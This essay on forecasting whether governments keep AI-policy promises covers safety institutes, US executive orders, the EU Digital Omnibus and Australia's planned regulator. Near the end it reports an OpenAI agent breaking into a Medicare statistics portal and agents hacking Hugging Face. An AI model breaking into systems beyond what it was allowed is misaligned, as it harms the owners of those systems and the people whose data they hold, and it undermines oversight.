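Governments founded these institutes quickly, partly because several placed them inside existing bodies. Six of the seven opened within about seven months of the promise, well above the 56 percent base rate for promises of change. Britain was fastest because it converted a taskforce that already had money and staff. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea came out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

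The record somewhat overstates how often governments follow through, because a list of institutes leaves out countries that talked about one and never founded it. Australia joined the international network of institutes in 2024, a year before it promised an institute of its own. Even so, the probability that a rich country founds an institute within two years of specifically promising one is high, perhaps 85 or 90 percent.

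A forecaster should also check whether promised money is new. In its June 2026 strategy, Canada promises its institute $50 million, the same amount the 2024 federal budget set aside to create it. If this is the same money, the strategy gives the institute no additional funding.

#### What the institutes may do

An institute can have money and staff without having the right to see a model. South Korea has provided for its institute in law, but most others exist only by government decision, and the British institute relies on companies' goodwill for access. In September 2026 the White House asked American AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days. The institute could not count on being able to do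 its best-known work during that time, even though its budget had not changed.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the AI Security Institute should rely less on testing models before release. They suggest that it help build up a British industry of AI assurance companies and do more research on how to verify what AI systems are doing. Helping to build up the industry would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. It could also change the institute's purpose, so the government could nominally fulfil a promise to "keep the AI Security Institute" while the institute did less testing.

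The mandates of the British and American institutes have already shifted. When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, it told the institute to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons and to leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and gave it a mandate that put more weight on national security and American companies' interests. Both institutes were still testing advanced models in 2026, but a 2024 forecast that they would keep their names and full mandates would have been wrong.

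### Whether early money predicts survival

None of the seven institutes is known to have closed. Until at least a few do, we can't test whether early funding protects institutes by comparing how long the well-funded ones and the others last.

Comparing Britain and the United States provides a weaker test. The taskforce that became the British institute started with £100 million, while Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in its first year. The British institute has since hired a large technical staff and received more funding. It survived a change of governing party in 2024 and, in 2026, a change of prime minister and the abolition of its parent department. Its departing chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became its vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The American institute also survived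 a change of governing party, but its leadership has been less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

This fits the idea that early money helps an institute survive, but it fits equally well with political will producing both the money and the survival. Sunak funded the institute because he cared about AI safety, and he would probably have defended it whatever its budget. The extra £120 million in 2026 followed a series of security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was a response to alarm. If political will is the cause, the budget is still a useful sign for a forecaster because it is easier to observe than will. But a campaigner who wins a one-off grant for an institute that ministers dislike should not expect it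 to last as long as Britain's.

Money may have some effect apart from political will, because an institute that can pay for good staff produces things that others come to depend on, which makes it harder to close. The British institute, for example, built Inspect, a free software tool for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. To separate the effect of money from that of political will, researchers would need institutes whose budgets rose or fell for unrelated reasons, such as a cut that applied equally to every public body. They can't make that comparison yet because there are so few institutes, and most are less than three years old.

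For now, the best starting point for forecasting whether a government will keep a promise to keep an existing institute open is the 89 percent rate for status quo pledges. Funding already planned for several years justifies a slightly higher forecast, because the government would have to decide to stop it. A budget that runs out within the forecast period justifies a lower one, because someone would have to renew it.

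## Presidential orders that were carried out and then revoked

A budget planned for several years makes a commitment harder to cancel, but many American commitments on AI have depended only on a president's signature. Two executive orders from Donald Trump's first term were still in force almost two years after Joe Biden replaced him, yet researchers could confirm that only about a quarter of the requirements in those orders and a related law had been carried out. Agencies finished most of the early tasks in Biden's own order on time, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

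Forecasters can estimate the chance that a commitment will be in operation on a given date by multiplying the chance that the government carries it out by the chance that it then lasts until that date. For example, if agencies have an 80 percent chance of carrying out an order, and the order then has a 50 percent chance of surviving the next change of president, the chance that it is still in operation afterwards is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent.

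### How an executive order assigns work

An executive order must rest on powers the president has under the Constitution or existing law. Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), cites both in its first sentence. Courts can overturn an order that exceeds those powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, judges may ask whether the president can act at all, or how much power Congress delegated.

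An order typically gives an official a task and a deadline counted from the day of signing. Biden's order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that develop the most powerful models. She could require this of private companies because the Defense Production Act of 1950 already gave the president powers over industry for national defense.

A presidential order cannot provide the money needed to carry it out. Biden gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker quotes the order as requiring the department to carry out the plan only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) reported that agencies had permission to hire more AI experts but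 already found it hard to attract engineers from Silicon Valley.

### What agencies did with earlier AI orders

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined three measures from Trump's first term: a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the texts into 45 requirements and searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had met each one. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

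The researchers could confirm that agencies had met 12 of the 45 requirements, or 27 percent. (Their text gives 11, but the percentages add up only with 12.) Agencies had missed seven, and the researchers could not tell whether they had met the other 26. The first version of the study, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), gives the share as less than 40 percent, which is true but makes the record sound better than it was.

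Much of the completed work was late or thin. The White House budget office published its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline. Agencies with regulatory powers then had to publish plans, but only five of the 41 agencies probably covered by this requirement did so, and the Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. Agencies also had to publish lists of how they used AI, but 23 of the 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier survey had found using AI had published no list.

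The statute had the worst record. It set deadlines for four requirements, and agencies missed all of them. One requirement was for government-wide guidance on buying and using AI, which was still missing in December 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four requirements are too few to show that agencies neglect statutes more than orders, but they show that agencies can fail to carry out a law even when it stays in force.

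Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of technical staff and committed senior officials, made worse by vague instructions. The orders did not specify which agencies they covered, or whether an agency that used no AI had to say so. When the researchers asked a member of the responsible committee which agencies had to publish plans, they got no answer.

They also mention that officials may put less effort into an order they expect the next president to cancel. Trump signed the 2020 order after losing the election, so this could explain some of its poor results. It is a weaker explanation for the 2019 order, which he signed with almost two years of his term left.

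### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* counts 150 requirements in it. These had clearer tasks, owners and deadlines than the requirements in the earlier orders. Biden also addressed the lack of leadership by having agencies appoint chief AI officers. Stanford HAI's follow-up study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, found significant progress on this.

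The order's strongest safety duties fell on companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, the measures protecting the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order also called for guidelines for testing models and a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus.

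In July 2024, the Biden White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that agencies had met every deadline so far. By October, it reported in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that they had completed more than one hundred actions, all on schedule.

After 90 days, the White House listed all 21 tasks then due as complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11, judged eight to be in progress and found no conclusive evidence for two. After 180 days, the Stanford researchers could confirm 49 of 69 tasks, or 71 percent. Some of the rest may have been finished but not made public, since publishing an assessment of weak points in the power grid, for example, would help attackers.

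The reporting duty on AI developers shows why the counts differed. The White House called it complete in January 2024. Stanford HAI still listed it as "in progress" that spring because the Commerce Department had not said which companies had to comply and the duty required ongoing reports. The White House said that by October companies had notified the department of their test results and training plans, but the department had not proposed a rule for quarterly reports until September.

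#### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal it, so pledge research would count the revocation as a fulfilled pledge, though an unusually easy one. Three days later, Trump signed another order that gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. The text, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, also has a section on how to handle what agencies had done under Biden's order.

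Much of that work continued in some form.

| Part of Biden's AI program | After the revocation |
|---|---|
| Duty on developers to report training and test results | Ended |
| Rules for agencies' own use and purchase of AI | The budget office issued two new memoranda |
| Institute for testing AI models | New name and mandate, still testing models |
| National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power | Still running, with more than 600 research teams supported |
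| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Still a condition of federal funding for life sciences |

The new memoranda aimed to speed up agencies' use and purchase of AI, according to GAO. The testing institute kept making voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026 it was due to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under new agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government could therefore still learn about some new models, but only from companies that chose to cooperate.

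The order's completion rate and its revocation both reveal little about what happened to a particular safety measure. People interested in model testing should have asked about the institute, and those interested in mandatory disclosure should have asked about the reporting duty.

### The first year of the AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, with 103 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, checked them against public evidence up to August 27, 2026, in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It rated seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented, and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33.

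Together, the first two groups make up 59 percent of the total, which happens to equal the share of pledges that governing parties at least partially fulfilled in the 12-country study. But only 7 percent of the recommendations were complete, and much of the partial progress was only first steps. The Commerce Department, for example, had received 78 applications for a program to export American AI but had not publicly chosen any export package. The Department of Energy had selected sites for data centers, but the Wilson Center found no completed data center that it could credit to the plan. The Wilson Center is sympathetic to the plan in its review and attributes slow construction to how hard it has become to build anything in America, so hostility is unlikely to explain the low number of completed recommendations.

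The record on safety is also mixed. The testing institute published evaluations of several Chinese models, including one with its British counterpart, but there was no public sign of how agencies used the findings. The plan also called for stronger enforcement of DNA screening and a way for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers, but the Wilson Center found neither.

### Whether countable tasks inflate completion rates

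An agency can produce the dozens of reports, memoranda and task forces that an order may require without changing anything outside government. Critics can therefore object that high completion rates reflect how easy the tasks were to count. The clearest example is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it selected from Biden's order. The auditors chose these requirements, which concerned management and hiring, because the expectations were clear, so the result is weak evidence about whether agencies carried out the other 137.

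| Program | Checked by | Tasks | Confirmed | Partial or in progress | Not verifiable | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of 2019 and 2020, AI in Government Act | Lawrence and colleagues | 45 | 12 | – | 26 | 7 |
| Biden's order, 90 days | Stanford HAI | 21 | 11 | 8 | 2 | – |
| Biden's order, 180 days | Stanford HAI | 69 | 49 | – | – | – |
| Biden's order, management and hiring | GAO | 13 | 13 | – | – | – |
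| AI Action Plan, one year | Wilson Center | 103 | 7 | 63 | 33 | – |

The Action Plan's record supports the objection. According to the Wilson Center, departments made the most progress where they only had to issue a document, and less where they needed construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

Clearer instructions and closer attention from the White House probably explain much of the improvement under Biden. Easy tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the orders of 2019 and 2020 also asked largely for plans, reports and lists, and agencies visibly completed few of them. A countable task can also be hard. The duty on AI developers had a 90-day deadline and was among the most demanding parts of Biden's order.

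Counting only what the public can verify also lowers the measured rates. If agencies had met half of the 26 uncertain requirements in the 2022 study, the true rate would have been 25 of 45, or 56 percent, about twice the confirmed rate.

It is better to sort the tasks by what they require before applying a completion rate. For example, an order might have 80 tasks that require only a document and 20 that require companies to change what they do. If agencies complete 95 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, the overall rate is 84 percent. A forecaster who applies that rate to a new safety duty on companies will be badly overconfident, because agencies complete only 40 percent of tasks of that kind.

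### Why some commitments outlast a president

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) analyzed all the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Its results support the theory that an order's lifespan depends on its features and on changes in the political climate. Later research extended the analysis to 2021 and found that presidents had revoked about a quarter of all orders. Orders were more likely to be revoked when the other party took over the White House. Those with immediate effects on government property or staff were about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked, since revoking an order does not bring back land the government has sold.

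The three-quarters figure is a poor base rate for an order like Biden's. Many orders survive because nobody cares about them, and many revocations only clear out obsolete orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders at once, almost a quarter of all the revocations in the original data. New presidents usually revoke only a few of their predecessor's orders. Barack Obama rescinded nine of George W. Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. An order that the other party has campaigned against is far more likely to be among those few, so its chance of surviving a change of party is probably well below one half.

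Interest groups may also affect which orders last. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model to argue that a president's order can last if it strengthens groups that then defend it. The paper is not about AI, but its argument would fit the survival of the Biden-era program that gives research teams free computing power, since those teams have an obvious reason to defend it. The duty to report test results, which was revoked, gave no similar group a direct benefit, and Stanford HAI recorded pushback against it from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. However, Trump's party objected to regulating AI companies, which could by itself explain the same pattern.

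Even a neglected statute can limit what a new president does. The AI in Government Act still required guidance on how agencies use AI, which probably helps explain why Trump's budget office replaced Biden's memoranda instead of leaving agencies without guidance. Trump's 2020 order first required the lists of AI uses, and Congress then wrote them into the defense authorization act for 2023, so a president can no longer abolish them by executive order.

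Funded bodies fall between orders and statutes in how well they last. A body with staff and users can outlive the order it was meant to support, as the testing institute did, but its leaders can change its purpose and Congress can end its funding. A safety measure is most likely to last when a statute creates the duty and a funded body enforces it. The United States does not yet have this combination for frontier AI.

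### The federal position in December 2026

Trump's own measures on frontier AI safety in 2026 were mostly voluntary. On June 2 he signed an order that favors rapid innovation and cooperation with companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order's central element as a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government on the cybersecurity implications of new models.

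Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading companies met officials at the White House in August, which resulted in a framework for government reviews of frontier models. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A forecaster could therefore score the promise to create a framework as fulfilled, but could not check whether the government follows it.

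On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a further accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

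The companies made most of these promises, but Trump made two that anyone can check. He said he would name someone within days to oversee the accord, and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's sentence about legislation, "it may make sense to codify these steps", doesn't commit him to anything. He called the accord "morally binding", which means a company can leave it without breaking the law and the next president can ignore it.

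Only Congress can make such duties last. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

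None of the three is law, and any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won control of both houses of the next Congress in the November elections. After the vote, Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. A forecaster should therefore give much more weight to a bill's Republican supporters than to the size of the Democratic majority.

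Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019) reports that presidents and governors tend to act alone less often when the other party controls the legislature. Thrower argues that this is because a legislature with enough capacity can retaliate. A president who can't get a bill through the new Congress can still sign an order, but Congress will be able to hold hearings and cut budgets, so the election result alone is not a good reason to expect more orders on AI.

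Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, and the president who takes office in January 2029 would be responsible for nearly all of the enforcement.

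## Outside pressure and the postponement of binding rules

Even a government that controls its parliament and all its ministries can struggle to keep a promise, because companies, markets and other governments react to what it does. Britain, for example, fears losing access to American models. The European Union and South Korea passed the kind of binding AI rules that Britain has not, and Australia proposed some, but all three later delayed, softened or dropped parts of them.

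### Globalization and broken promises

Schneider and Thomson argue that close ties to the world economy make promises harder to keep. A recession abroad can take away the money a government needs to keep a promise, and a trade agreement can forbid the promised policy. Companies can also lobby against the policy with a credible threat to move elsewhere.

They tested this on 7,770 pledges by parties that went on to govern, from the same 12 countries as the research on coalitions. They measured economic exposure with the KOF Economic Globalization Index, which combines a country's trade and foreign investment with the rules that govern them. Scores ranged from 40 to 91, with the United States in the 1970s and 1980s among the least exposed cases and Ireland around 2000 among the most.

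When the index was one standard deviation higher (about 12 points), the odds that a party at least partially fulfilled a pledge were 39 percent lower (odds ratio 0.61). With other factors at their averages, the chance of at least partial fulfillment was 68 percent in a country where the index was one standard deviation below the mean and 48 percent where it was one standard deviation above.

The effect was stronger for center-left parties than for right-wing ones, whose promises more often suit international business. It was not statistically significant for the most right-wing programs, but there were only seven of these, and American Republicans and British Conservatives wrote five of them between 1983 and 1992. The result is therefore weak evidence that right-wing parties today are unaffected.

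The results by type of pledge are more relevant to AI. In six countries the researchers could separate promises to cut taxes or programs from promises to expand them, and both from a remaining group that consists mainly of promises to change rules and regulations. Globalization had no significant effect on promises of cuts, but the odds ratio for the group with the rule changes was 0.51. (The contrast is less certain than it looks. Only 422 of the pledges promised cuts, and a model that compared the types directly found no significant difference between them.)

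Some third factor could make countries both more open and worse at keeping promises. To check, Schneider and Thomson used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. They chose the earlier globalization of all other countries, giving nearby countries more weight. A country tends to open up when its neighbors do, but its neighbors' past openness should not otherwise affect whether its government keeps promises. The effect of openness remained negative and significant. That assumption is open to doubt, since neighbors in Western Europe also share laws and political trends.

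The theory fits the change over time less well, because globalization rose between the 1970s and the 2000s, yet parties did not keep noticeably fewer promises. The statistical model accounts for this with an offsetting trend, in which the odds of a promise being kept are about three times as high in the 2000s as in the 1970s when governments are compared only within the same country and globalization is held constant. If that is right, something else made promises much easier to keep over the same period. It is not obvious what that was, so the direction of globalization's effect is more believable than its exact size.

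A British migration pledge shows how outside pressure works. In 2010 the Conservatives promised to cut net migration below 100,000 a year. Cambridge Blog's *Promises made, promises kept* (2026) recounts that, once in office, they ran into EU rules on free movement and employers who depended on migrant workers. Their coalition partners, the Liberal Democrats, also disliked the pledge. But Vince Cable, a Liberal Democrat minister at the time, told researchers that "the real reason wasn't our obstruction", and the Conservatives kept missing the target after 2015, when they governed alone.

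A forecaster should apply the odds ratio only to the difference between a country and the countries used to calculate the base rate. Suppose the base rate for a promise of new regulation is 60 percent, and the country is one standard deviation more open than those countries. The odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.51, or 0.77, and the probability falls to 43 percent. If the base rate comes from the country's own recent record, it already includes most of the effect of its openness.

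The index does not measure how much a country depends on a few foreign AI developers, or how much it fears those developers' home government. In January 2026 the law firm Lewis Silkin suggested that American caution about regulation had discouraged other governments from passing AI laws, which it called the "Washington effect". The firm based this on impression rather than measurement. Its suggestion fits Britain's record well but Australia's plans of late 2026 poorly.

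### Postponement, dilution and abandonment

Forecasters need to distinguish three ways a government can change a promise under pressure. It can postpone the promise by setting a later date without changing the content, dilute it by asking for less than it first said it would, or abandon it by dropping the plan without setting a new date.

When a forecasting question resolves, a postponed duty counts as unfulfilled on the original deadline, and a diluted one usually counts as partially fulfilled. A promise that a government abandons and later revives needs a new forecast.

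### Europe's missing AI authorities

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves much of its enforcement to the member states. It set a legal deadline of August 2, 2025 for each state to name a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify them. The European Commission may start infringement proceedings against a state that names no market surveillance authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

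The number of states that met the deadline depends on what counts as meeting it. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) found that only Denmark and Lithuania had designated their authorities in law on time. A week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 governments had not sent a bill to parliament. *Ready, set, regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) counted seven states that had set up a single point of contact, the authority that deals with the public and with other countries' supervisors. That list omits Denmark, so it is not a full record of which states had acted.

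Progress after the deadline was slow. The Commission's list of contact points had grown to only eight by March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that nine states had designated both authorities by June 17, 2026. Another 12 had a bill pending, had announced their choice, or had appointed one of the two authorities, and six had appointed neither. On the strict standard, 7 percent of states met the deadline, and a third had finished ten and a half months after it.

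By then, all 27 states had met a different requirement, to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, though some had also missed its November 2024 deadline. Meeting it mostly meant identifying existing bodies, whereas the other requirement often needed a new law and a decision about which agency would gain power.

The results show no clear pattern by type of government. Coalitions run most EU countries, and they ran at least six of the nine that had finished: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. Malta and Greece both have single-party majority governments, but Malta had also finished while Greece had appointed neither authority. The EU has too few single-party governments to draw much from this comparison about coalitions.

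Pinto's explanations are more useful. French agencies reportedly disagreed over who should get which powers, and an early election slowed Germany. Luxembourg's government sent its bill to parliament in December 2024, well ahead of the deadline, but the bill had still not become law 18 months later. Forecasters should therefore allow for a long wait in parliament even when a bill is introduced on time.

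### The Digital Omnibus

The missing authorities then became a reason to delay the Act itself. In late 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the new dates mainly to delays in setting up the national authorities and in producing the technical standards that show companies how to comply.

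The European Parliament backed its version by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on May 7, and Parliament approved it on June 16. It took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

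| Subject | Before | After | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants | Duties from August 2, 2026 | Duties from December 2, 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Duties from August 2, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | Postponed by four months |
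| Staff's understanding of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it | Diluted |
| AI as a "safety component" of a product | Broader definition | Only AI that could affect the safety of people or property | Diluted |
| AI tools that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No explicit ban | Banned | Added |

The Omnibus postponed some duties, weakened others and added a ban. It also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the law on machine safety, which is supposed to gain equivalent requirements by August 2028. Whether this move weakens the rules will depend on those requirements, which the Commission still has to write.

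The delay matters less for the safety of the most powerful models than it may seem, because the postponed duties apply to particular uses of AI, while a separate part of the Act covers developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office supervises those developers, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes new powers for the office, including on-site inspections. It would therefore be a coding error to count the Omnibus as Europe's retreat from regulating frontier AI.

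#### Votes and objections

The final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against, most Greens voted in favor, and three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the abstentions. The vote is a poor measure of support for the delay, because members had to accept or reject the delay and the ban on sexual images together.

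The most obvious objection to the postponement is that governments benefited from their own lateness. They missed the deadline for naming authorities, and the lack of authorities then helped justify postponing the rules those authorities would enforce. In 2025, according to Pinto, digital rights groups had instead asked the Commission to press the member states to name their authorities and fund them properly.

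A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Postponing the duties by 16 months therefore also exempts systems launched during that time, even after the duties begin. Many AI products change often, which limits the effect, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

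### South Korea's grace period

South Korea gave companies more time in a different way, by saying it would not impose fines under its AI Basic Act for at least the first year. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires companies, among other things, to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses and of models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

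The duties apply during that year, but fines are suspended. A coder should record the promise of a law as fulfilled and assess its enforcement separately. The grace period probably makes little difference to the largest developers, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Their reputation and relations with the government are stronger reasons to comply.

### Whether delay makes a better rule

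The best case for the European delay is that a duty protects nobody if companies can't tell what it requires and no one can enforce it. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are fairly general, and standards turn them into specific tests and procedures. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the standards before the duties begin. Without them, a small company might spend heavily on the wrong precautions or withdraw a harmless product. In most member states, it would also have lacked a full set of authorities to consult. A chaotic start could discredit the whole law and make it easier to repeal.

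This is a serious argument, although a body that writes standards has an interest in making it. But extra time helps only if somebody uses it. Governments were already in breach of the law in September 2025, and over the next six months the number of contact points on the Commission's list rose by one. Legislators wrote in the Omnibus preamble that the Commission should ensure that standards and guidance arrive "in due time", but the preamble creates no duty. Companies that prepared for August 2026 may also conclude that they should have waited.

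Korea's method avoids some of these problems. Companies and officials learn how the duties work in practice, and nobody pays a fine for an honest mistake. Countries with no supervisor would have found this method harder to copy. Europe could still have started the simpler duties, such as keeping records, on time and postponed only those that depended on missing standards.

One delay to a fixed date is defensible on these grounds, but a second would suggest that the reasons were excuses. Forecasters can check well before December 2027 whether the standards have been published and the authorities have staff. If not, another postponement becomes much more likely.

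### Australia's guardrails and the Medicare breach

The Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI in a September 2024 consultation paper. A consultation paper is a weaker commitment than a manifesto pledge, but other officials took the proposal into account. In July 2025 the Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* still listed the guardrails among the measures that might fill gaps in health law.

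In its December 2025 plan for AI, the Australian government chose to rely on existing law. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's section on safety, leaves each regulator responsible for AI in its own field, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) adds that the government had scrapped a proposed advisory body of AI experts. The government had abandoned the guardrails, since it replaced them with another approach and set no later date for them. The *National AI Plan* (Australian Government, 2025) carries a disclaimer that it does not indicate "commitment by the Commonwealth to a particular course of action". Such wording is routine in government publications, but it is a reason not to treat everything in the plan as a pledge.

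The government's position began to shift again on July 15, 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an AI office in his own department and an end to the case-by-case approach. FBC News' *Just more bureaucracy* (2026) reports that this followed months of pressure from the technology industry and advocates, so pressure from companies does not always work against a national policy. In The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*, Albanese argues that national standards would "enhance our appeal to international investors", whereas the usual fear is that rules drive investment away.

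He did not yet know that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, points out that the breach also exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defenses, which rules for AI companies would not close.

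The government's plans soon became firmer. By September 25 it was considering laws from 2027 that could make companies report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On November 10 Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that would enforce standards set in law on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that a rapid review of the breach made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned behavior (AI acting against its developers' or users' intentions) and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

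Albanese began changing course two months before he heard about the breach, so the breach can't explain the whole change. It probably does explain why the government promised a regulator. In July the Greens were still calling for an independent one, and by November the government had promised its own.

This new promise is easier to check than the guardrails were, because it specifies a body, a group of companies and a legal form. Labor has a majority in the lower house and can pass bills in the Senate with the Greens' support. But the companies are mostly American, so Australia may face the same threats of delayed releases that worry British ministers. Australia's government has promised such standards even though its market is smaller than Britain's, which weakens the British claim that no country can act alone. However, Australia has not yet passed the law or seen how companies respond.

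### How long an incident keeps a promise alive

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at roughly the same time. The Medicare breach met this definition in September, when OpenAI disclosed it. John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that such events open a short window for new policy, and that the people who benefit already have a proposal ready. Thomas Birkland compared disasters in the United States and found that they led to more policy change where an organized group of experts was pressing for it. Scientists and engineers formed such a group for earthquakes, but there was largely no equivalent for hurricanes.

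For example, Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on who should pay for oil spills. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. Drafts of the law already existed, so the accident mainly ended a deadlock.

The European ban on sexual images fits this account. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links it to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The harm was easy to understand, the remedy was narrow, and the Omnibus was already before Parliament. Britain also added its new clause on AI companies to an existing bill. But the law that banned the images also postponed the high-risk duties, so public anger about one harm did not protect the rules on others.

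Governments can also fail to keep a promise even after an incident. British plans for compulsory testing lapsed in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Cases like this are easy to overlook because historians of regulation usually start with the laws that passed and work back to the accidents before them. A forecaster who relies on famous cases will overestimate how often an incident leads to a law.

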